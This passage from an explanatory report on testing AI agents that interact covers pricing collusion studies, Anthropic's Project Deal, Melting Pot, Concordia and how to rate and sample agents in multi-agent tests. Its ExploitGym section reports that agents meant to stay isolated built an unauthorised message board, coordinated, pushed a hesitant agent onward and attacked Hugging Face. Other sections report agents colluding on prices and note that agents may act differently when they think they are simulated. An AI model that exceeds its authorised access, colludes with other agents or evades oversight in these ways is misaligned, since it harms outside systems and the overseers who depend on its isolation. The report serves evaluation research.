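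No public list showed which stations had installed the pricing software, so Assad and colleagues inferred this from how the stations set their prices. They looked for structural breaks, which are points where a pattern changes abruptly and stays changed. For example, a station that suddenly starts adjusting its prices many more times a day may have started using the software. Most of the breaks came around the time the software became widely available, which supports this inference, though some stations may have changed how they set prices for other reasons.

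Stations that adopt the software may also differ from those that don't. If a station adopts it because business is picking up on its street, its margin (the gap between the retail and wholesale price) might have risen even without it. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues used adoption by a station's headquarters as an instrument, meaning something that affects whether the station adopts but shouldn't otherwise affect its margin. When headquarters signs up for the software, each of its stations becomes more likely to use it, whatever is happening on that station's street.

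Adoption raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted.

If the software had raised margins simply by estimating demand better, margins should also have risen at stations without rivals. They did not, so the rise at other stations probably came from weaker competition.

The published abstract doesn't give the size of the rise, but in a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues put the rise in margins at 28% in markets with two stations when both adopted, and found no change when only one did. The effect on the pump price is smaller. With made-up figures, if fuel sells for €1.40 a litre and the station's margin is 8 cents, a 28% rise in the margin adds about 2.2 cents, or 1.6% of the price.

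A station with no rivals nearby is about as close as a real market gets to a single-agent test. Testing the software only there would have shown no effect on margins. Testing it at one of two competing stations would also have shown no effect, provided the other station hadn't adopted it. The harm to drivers appeared only when competing stations both used the software, as in the simulated markets where pricing programs learned to keep prices high.

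The study can't show how the programs raised margins. They may have learned to punish price cuts, like Calvano and colleagues' programs, or their prices may have drifted up together, like those in Baek and colleagues' model. Either would produce higher margins, so to tell them apart, someone would have to examine how the programs respond to a rival's price cut.

### Buying and selling for colleagues

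A company that runs its own market can create a comparison group by assigning agents at random. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week market in which 69 employees let Claude buy and sell belongings for them. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to trade, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without checking back with anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and swapped them.

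Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, including the one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Anthropic could therefore compare how the same person and the same items fared with a stronger and a weaker agent.

People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, which are substantial differences given the median price of $12. The more capable model was also better at bargaining, as would be expected if solo ability carries over, but this is only one pair of models.

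These gains also depend on which agent the other side uses. If a seller and a buyer both switch from Haiku to Opus and the two effects add up, the price rises by only 23 cents. Most of what a better agent earns its owner comes from the other person in the deal, so a test of one agent's bargaining profit would overstate what everyone would gain from an upgrade.

The participants barely noticed the difference found through random assignment, so a customer survey would have missed it. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

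Goods changed hands in only one of the all-Opus markets, so the comparison between models relies on agreements that nobody carried out. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic didn't make the market especially competitive, so the trial provides little evidence about whether the agents would have cheated strangers for more money.

### Agents that were supposed to be alone

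The agents in Project Deal were meant to interact. In an evaluation OpenAI ran in July 2026, agents interacted even though they weren't supposed to.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking skills. Each agent had its own task, and OpenAI meant to keep them fully isolated from one another. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated on a message board that the agents had set up without permission. Between 8 and 13 July, the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

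More than 50 agents were cooperating within a few hours of the first message. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents agreed on words for pausing or vetoing an action, but they still sometimes interfered with each other.

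Some agents even put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the others. In Yadav and colleagues' game, by contrast, o3 agents often withheld information they could have shared without losing anything, despite instructions to cooperate. The models are different and about a year apart, so it would be risky to treat either result as typical of AI agents.

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. A solo capability score would therefore have underestimated what these agents could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this work brought no improvement, so the agents' final scores wouldn't have shown the cooperation either.

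When a tester runs thousands of copies of an agent at the same time on connected systems, a single-agent test can become a multi-agent one without anyone changing it. Each copy may become part of the others' environment, and the results may then depend on how many copies are running. The tester therefore has to check that the copies are isolated from each other.

The agents also influenced each other's behaviour. One paused after reasoning that it shouldn't harm outside systems without authorisation. Another agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued. Other agents read the board, called the attack unethical and refused to take part. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal model, so differences between models probably can't explain most of this variation. A tester who had watched a single copy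 refuse might have wrongly expected the rest to refuse too.

The share of agents involved in the incident depends on which agents you count. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than about 6% of them used the message board. But of the 533 agents active on the board during the main period of the attack, over 90% joined in. Neither figure shows how often agents would behave like this in another test or in ordinary use.

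The cause is also uncertain. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents with impossible tasks had more reason to look for help. OpenAI also believes the unauthorised communication began because agents trained to work in teams carried the habit over to tasks they were meant to do alone. The independent investigators didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. They also relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack.

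OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym under different conditions. Using the harness and system prompt from the public version of ChatGPT could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. The METR and Redwood report does not independently confirm this figure, but if it is right, a model's behaviour in a bare test harness can be a very poor guide to its behaviour in a product, and vice versa.

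## How to test agents that interact

OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents became a group by accident. Anyone who puts agents together to test them has to decide who they meet, what to record, and how many games to run before drawing a conclusion.

### Choosing the co-players

The tester can fill the other seats with four kinds of co-player:

- *Copies of the tested agent* are easy to arrange and show what happens if everybody buys the same product. But copies share blind spots, like the shopkeeper and manager in Anthropic's office who both liked the onion contract.
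- *Other current models* are probably what a deployed agent will meet. Developers update and withdraw them, though, so nobody can repeat the test exactly a year later.
- *Scripted programs* never change, which makes them useful for comparing this year's agents with last year's. They can also take over one side of an exchange, as in Yadav and colleagues' game. They can't do anything their author didn't think of.
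- *People* do think of such things, as the journalists with the forged board minutes showed. They are also slow and expensive, and they get bored.

An agent should be tested only with co-players it wasn't trained against. Otherwise a good score may just show that the agent has learned those partners' habits.

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built a set of tests around this rule. Their agents were small programs that learned from images of simple game worlds, not language models, but a tester can use the same steps for any kind of agent:

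1. Publish the game, and let developers train their agents in it as much as they like.
2. Separately train some background players to behave in particular ways, such as cleaning a shared river only when others clean it. Check over 10 to 30 games that they do, and keep them away from the developers.
3. Mix the two groups. In "resident" mode the tested agents are the majority, and in "visitor" mode they are the minority.
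4. Average the rewards of the tested agents only.
5. Compare that average with two reference agents, one that acts at random and one that trains directly on the test.

A "universalization" mode, in which every player is a copy of the same agent, also tests what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

In one game that illustrates what visitor mode can test, sixteen players eat and replant 348 berry plants in three colours. At each step, an unripe berry ripens with probability 0.000005 × b, where b is the number of plants of its colour. When every plant is unripe, an all-green field produces about 0.61 ripe berries per step (348 × 348 × 0.000005), compared with about 0.20 for a field with equal numbers of each colour.

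In one scenario, four visitors who prefer red berries join twelve players who always plant green. A red berry is worth 2 points to a visitor, and any other berry is worth 1. An all-green field yields 0.61 berries per step for all sixteen players to share, worth 0.61 points at the visitors' values. A mixed field yields only 0.20 berries per step, worth an average of 1.33 points each to a visitor, or 0.27 points in total. The visitors should therefore plant green too, even though they prefer red.

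### Good with friends, bad with strangers

Leibo and colleagues found that agents often did well with the partners they had trained with and badly with strangers. In two coordination games, agents trained to share their rewards did about as well in training as selfish ones. Among strangers, the reward-sharing agents scored closer to an agent acting at random. They had only learned to cooperate, so players who didn't cooperate could exploit them.

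If a group test covers only one set of co-players, its results may not transfer to another set, just as solo results may not transfer to a group.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios, and let players in the same game have different roles. Its results also show that a group score is easy to misread. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat every trained agent. The background cooks were competent, and the random agent stayed out of their way while the trained ones interfered.

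In a coin-collecting game, none of the trained agents had learned to cooperate, as the researchers saw when they watched the games. The agents had all seemed to do well only because the random agent did so badly.

The ranking of the three learning algorithms also changed between the two versions, and the one that came last in 2021 came first in 2022. Agapiou and colleagues think this is mainly because they added a component to it that one of its competitors already had. Even when testers control the co-players, a ranking can depend on engineering details that have little to do with social skill.

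### The same test in words

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that used this method with language models. The agents talked to each other in five kinds of situation: friends choosing a pub when some might be closed, merchants haggling over prices, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and reality show contestants playing a series of small games.

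Twenty-five teams entered. All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a small Google model, so the teams could compete only on the harness around the model. They practised on public scenarios, then submitted their agents to be tested in 14 hidden scenarios with unfamiliar co-players.

The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). The average was close to 0.9 in one scenario but much lower in most. Only five agents clearly beat the organisers' baseline. Agents did worst when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Each of these lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

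Several participants said their agents scored much higher on the practice scenarios than on the hidden ones. Smith and colleagues suspect that the agents were fitted too closely to the practice scenarios, though the hidden ones may also have been harder. Either way, a buyer who saw only the practice scores would have expected too much of the agents.

Gemma 2 is old and sometimes produced text unrelated to the game, so these scores are weak evidence about current models. The split between public and hidden co-players is still worth copying.

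The contest measured whether agents find opportunities for mutual gain, and in most of its scenarios, doing so counts as good. But agents that collude also find mutual gain, as when two agents running vending machines agree to charge $3. A tester studying collusion needs scenarios in which agents should refuse the deal.

### When every agent meets every other

A tester with several agents can make a pairing table by having each agent play each of the others, then average the results. This works well if the agents can be ranked from best to worst, but that may not be possible.

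Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 90% of their games:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Average if C enters twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 90% | 10% | 50% | 37% |
| B | 10% | – | 90% | 50% | 63% |
| C | 90% | 10% | – | 50% | 50% |

The three agents tie at 50%. If someone enters a second copy of C, B gets another easy opponent and A gets another hard one. B then leads the table by a wide margin, although no agent has changed. In a real tournament, a developer could cause this unintentionally by releasing three similar versions of a model.

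*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of such a cycle among three Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat another in 70% of games, the second version beat a program called Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo ratings, which chess uses, give each player a single number and so can't represent a cycle. They predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

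### Ratings that ignore copies

Balduzzi and colleagues propose a fix called Nash averaging, which rates every agent by how well it does against a particular mixture of agents. A mixture might be half A and half C. To compare two mixtures, an agent drawn at random from one plays an agent drawn at random from the other. At least one mixture is unbeatable on average, and the method rates agents against that one. If there are several, it uses the most even.

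The method measures results in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p of winning, so an even match counts as 0 and a 90% chance of winning as 2.2. In the three-agent example, the unbeatable mixture is a third of each agent. A's rating is

(0 + 2.2 − 2.2)/3 = 0,

and B and C also get 0. If C enters twice, the two copies split C's third between them. All the ratings stay at 0, and the copy no longer gives B an advantage.

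Single-agent benchmarks have the same problem, because their tasks can include near-copies too. Balduzzi and colleagues reanalysed results for 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games. A plain average ranked the best programs above the human. With Nash averaging, the human tied for first place, because the collection was full of games that suited the programs.

But a few lucky games between two closely matched agents can sharply change a third agent's rating. Suppose that A beats B and B beats C, each 82% of the time, while A and C are almost evenly matched. If C wins 50.1% of its games against A, the three form a cycle and get equal ratings. If A wins 50.1% instead, A beats everyone, so the mixture becomes all A, and B drops from joint first to the rating of an agent that loses 82% of its games.

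*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that the method may also judge agents on just a few tasks, and that it has no way to give important tasks more weight. A shop owner needs an agent that does well against the rivals on the same street, not against the most awkward mixture of rivals. If 60% of the neighbouring shops use B and 40% use C, A can expect to win 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10%, or 58% of the time. Anyone can do this calculation if the tester publishes the whole table and not just the averages.

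Nash averaging's biggest limitation for operational tasks is that it assumes two players, one of whom gains what the other loses. Vending-Bench Arena has three or four players, who can all gain at their customers' expense. According to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), extensions of Nash averaging to games like this may lose its protection against copies.

### What to score

In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a win rate tells you most of what you want to know. Elsewhere, the tester needs several measures. The drink market from the theory section shows why, if we add the day on which one cartel member cheats by dropping its price from $6 to $5:

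| | Both charge $4.67 | Both charge $6 | One charges $5, the other $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers' profits | $14.2 and $14.2 | $16 and $16 | $18 and $12 |
| Customers' surplus | $28.4 | $16 | $21 |
| Total surplus, as a share of the best attainable | 89% | 75% | 80% |
| Equality between sellers | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

*Group welfare against the best attainable* is the total surplus divided by $64, the surplus if both drinks sold at cost. A total of $48 is hard to interpret on its own, but dividing it by $64 gives 75%, which shows that a quarter of the possible benefit was lost. The tester can usually calculate the best attainable result in a simulation, but this may be impossible in a real market.

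*Harm to third parties* needs its own row because the sellers' profits don't measure it. Melting Pot similarly measures the background players' average reward, which shows whether the tested agents did well at those players' expense.

*Inequality* comes from a formula that Leibo and colleagues use for the background players. They add up the differences between every pair of rewards, counting each pair twice, divide by twice the number of players times the total reward, and subtract the result from 1. For the sellers who earn $18 and $12, that is 1 − 12/(2 × 2 × 30) = 0.9. Leibo and colleagues say the measure is 0 when one player gets everything, but with two players it can't go below 0.5.

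Equality alone is a bad guide. The cartel gets a perfect 1, and the day a member cheats gets the worst score in the table, even though customers prefer cheating to an intact cartel.

To measure *robustness to a bad actor*, the tester runs the test again with one member of the group replaced. In the fishing simulation, for example, five agents can each catch 10 tons a month forever. Suppose the tester replaces one with a script that always takes 20 tons, and the others carry on as before. The group now catches 60 tons a month. The stock falls from 100 tons to 40 and recovers to 80, then falls to 20 and recovers to 40. The third month's catch empties the lake, even though the group had a perfect score without the bad actor. The tester wants to know whether real agents notice in time, and what they do about it.

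The tester should also save every message. Messages can reveal agreements to fix prices and, in cooperative teams, faults that don't show in the finished work.

### Complete answers, false beliefs

*AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software operations. One agent passes on the name of a verified software image, and another agent, working from different information, names a different one. A third agent combines their work into a complete, valid file that is ready to use but doesn't include the verified image.

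To measure failures like this, they planted false statements and marked strings of text in teams of agents and tracked where these turned up later, using 900 tasks in software and data engineering. They gave one agent a false statement at the start, and a judge model outside the team flagged each later response that endorsed the statement or relied on it. Some of the marked strings were supposed to reach the last agent, while others were private and weren't supposed to appear in the team's next task.

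| Model | Responses influenced by the false statement | How far the marked string got | Private strings that leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 17.7% | 80.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 20.7% | 94.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.3% | 62.6% | 4.9% |

The teams still produced complete, relevant answers. A tester who checked only whether the work looked finished would have rated all three models as fine.

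The way the agents were connected also affected how far the marked string travelled. In teams of GPT-4.1 mini agents, it got nearly all the way when agents could reach each other directly, but only half as far when several agents sent their work to one that had to combine it. Across the models, a step in this second kind of team lost the string 1.6 to 5 times as often as a step in a simple chain. An agent with several inputs seems to drop details that appear in only one of them.

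Mazumder and colleagues designed each task for a particular arrangement, so some of this difference may come from the tasks rather than the arrangements. They argue, reasonably, that forcing a task into an arrangement nobody would use for it would be unrealistic.

The study also doesn't test whether teams with more false beliefs did worse work. It shows that checking for completeness is not enough, since a complete answer can still be wrong. But a good test of the finished product might have caught many of these failures, so the study doesn't show that every outcome test would be inadequate.

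The results give some support to the idea that general ability carries over. The study also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the four models' rankings on Chatbot Arena and on resistance to false beliefs had a correlation of 0.8. With only four models, though, random rankings would agree at least that well one time in six.

### How many games are enough?

Suppose a tester runs 20 games with five agents each. That produces 100 final balances, but they aren't 100 independent observations, because one price war lowers all five balances in a game. If the balances in the same game have a correlation of ρ, the usual formula for the effective number of observations is

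100 / (1 + 4ρ).

The effective sample size is 33 when ρ = 0.5 and 20, the number of games, when ρ = 1. Some questions, such as whether a cartel formed, have only one answer per game. The safest approach is to calculate one figure per game and treat the games as the sample. The games also have to be separate, with no shared memory or message board.

A tester needs many games to show that a model rarely does something. If a model colludes in a share p of games, the probability of seeing no collusion in n games is (1 − p)ⁿ. Claude Opus 5.5 did not collude in any of its four Arena games. A model that colludes in 47% of its games would show the same result about 8% of the time, and the 95% upper limit on Opus 5.5's collusion rate is 53%. A tester would need 59 games without any collusion to lower that limit to 5%.

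Comparing two models takes many games. Suppose one model colludes in half of its games and another in a quarter. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 58 games for each model.

Small differences in earnings are even harder to detect. GPT-5.6 Sol finished about $400 ahead of Opus 5 in the July round of the Arena. If the gap varies from game to game with a standard deviation of $2,000 (a made-up but plausible figure), detecting a true gap of $400 with the same reliability would take about 200 games.

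Many studies fall well short of this. Agapiou and colleagues trained each algorithm three times on each game. The agents in a training run learned together, so each single-game result comes from three independent groups, however many agents were in them.

### More groups than anyone can test

Ten models can form 45 different pairs and 120 different groups of three, or 220 groups of three if a group can include copies of the same model. Twenty models can form 15,504 groups of five without copies and 42,504 with them.

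If the roles differ, it also matters which model fills which role. Ten models can fill the four positions in the Beer Game in 10⁴ = 10,000 ways.

Playing 30 games with each of the 120 groups of three would mean 3,600 games. If each took five hours, the low end for a run of the first Vending-Bench, they would take just over two years to play one after another. A tester would run many at once to save time, but would still have to pay for all 3,600.

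Then a developer updates one of the models. It appears in 36 of the 120 groups, so 30% of the results are out of date. Each unchanged model shares 8 of its 36 groups with the updated one, so its average can also go up or down.

A paired design helps, in which the new version of an agent replaces the old one and the other agents stay the same. Keeping a few scripted agents and downloadable models in every round also helps, because no company can change or withdraw them.

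Nobody can test an agent in every possible group, so testers have to sample. They can draw co-players at random, giving more weight to those the agent is likely to meet, to estimate how it behaves on average across that mix. This doesn't guarantee how it will behave in any particular group, so a buyer who knows exactly which agents will work together should test that group.

### What existing tests leave out

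Of 32 papers on multi-agent evaluation found in a literature search, 26 measured miscoordination and only five measured collusion. All five collusion tests used party games, such as Werewolf and Avalon, in which players have secret teams. These games can show whether a model can deceive others as part of a team. But they openly reward deception, so they are weak evidence of whether the model would do the same in a task such as running a shop.

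Few of the 32 covered the dangers that AI developers' safety policies focus on. Three measured persuasion, one autonomy, and one the ability to do AI research. The autonomy test was the original Vending-Bench, which presumably counted as multi-agent because its shopkeeper gives orders to a sub-agent. Vending-Bench Arena, which wasn't on the list, partly fills the gap on collusion.

*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa et al.) criticises how researchers run such tests. Its review of about 110 papers found a heavy bias towards simplified environments made for language models. In most set-ups the agents take turns, whereas real agents act at the same time and can interrupt each other. La Malfa and colleagues also object that researchers tend to run a simulation and then report whatever interesting behaviour "emerged", with no agreed way to measure it or prove the claim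 wrong.

A tester can avoid the last problem by deciding in advance what would count as the behavior being tested. For collusion, the rule could be that two sellers discuss a minimum price and both keep to it for a week. Someone who doesn't know which model is which can then apply the rule to the messages. The tester can also run a second set of games in which the agents can't send messages. If prices are just as high in those games, the agreement probably wasn't the cause.

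### A staged procedure

Group tests are expensive, so it makes sense to start with cheap tests and drop the agents that fail them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* likewise recommends testing in stages that gradually increase the exposure to possible harm. For a buyer choosing among ten models to run a shop next to two others, the procedure could look like this:

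1. *Run each model alone.* Check that it can keep track of stock, set a sensible price and recognise a scam. Drop the models that can't do the job.
2. *Add scripted temptations.* A scripted rival proposes a price pact, a customer asks for a refund, and a supplier asks what its competitors charge. Drop the models that behave badly even here.
3. *Let copies play each other.* This shows what happens if the neighbours buy the same model, and whether small errors grow as they pass between agents.
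4. *Add strangers.* Draw two co-players at random for each game from models that the developer hasn't trained against. Record the customers' losses and the messages as well as the profits.
5. *Add a bad actor.* Replace one co-player with a script that lies or breaks agreements, and measure how much worse everyone does.
6. *Try it for real, with limits.* Give the agent a small budget, real customers, and a person who can stop it. Agents may behave differently when they think they are in a simulation, so no earlier stage can replace this one.

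The bar in the first stage should be low. A buyer who kept only the better solo performer of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 would have rejected the one that won in the Arena. Even with a low bar, a buyer can reject an agent that would have been useful in a team that checked its work.

To see what this costs, count one agent playing one full game as one run, and suppose that four of the ten models pass the first stage and none drops out later:

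| Stage | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 10 models × 5 games | 50 |
| Scripted temptations | 4 models × 20 games | 80 |
| Copies | 4 models × 20 games × 3 agents | 240 |
| Strangers | 4 models × 60 games × 3 agents | 720 |
| Bad actor | 4 models × 20 games × 2 agents | 160 |
| Total | | 1,250 |

Testing all 120 groups of three 30 times each would take 10,800 runs, and the staged version needs about 12% as many. The solo stage uses only 4% of the staged version's runs, and it removes six models that would have needed 300 runs each in the later stages. The 60 games with strangers are just enough to put the upper limit on a model's collusion rate below 5% if it never colludes in them.

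The table leaves out the staff time for the trial with real customers and the value of whatever the agent gives away during it. It also leaves out the work of reading the messages, which can be considerable. A judge model can do most of the reading, but Mazumder and colleagues' judge models disagreed with human readers on roughly 11% to 16% of the labels. People should therefore read a sample, along with every case that would rule a model out.

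The buyer also has to repeat some runs when a model changes. If the strangers come from the nine other models, each of those models appears in about two-ninths of the games, so replacing one means repeating about 160 runs. If the chosen model is updated, the buyer has to repeat all 305 of that model's runs.
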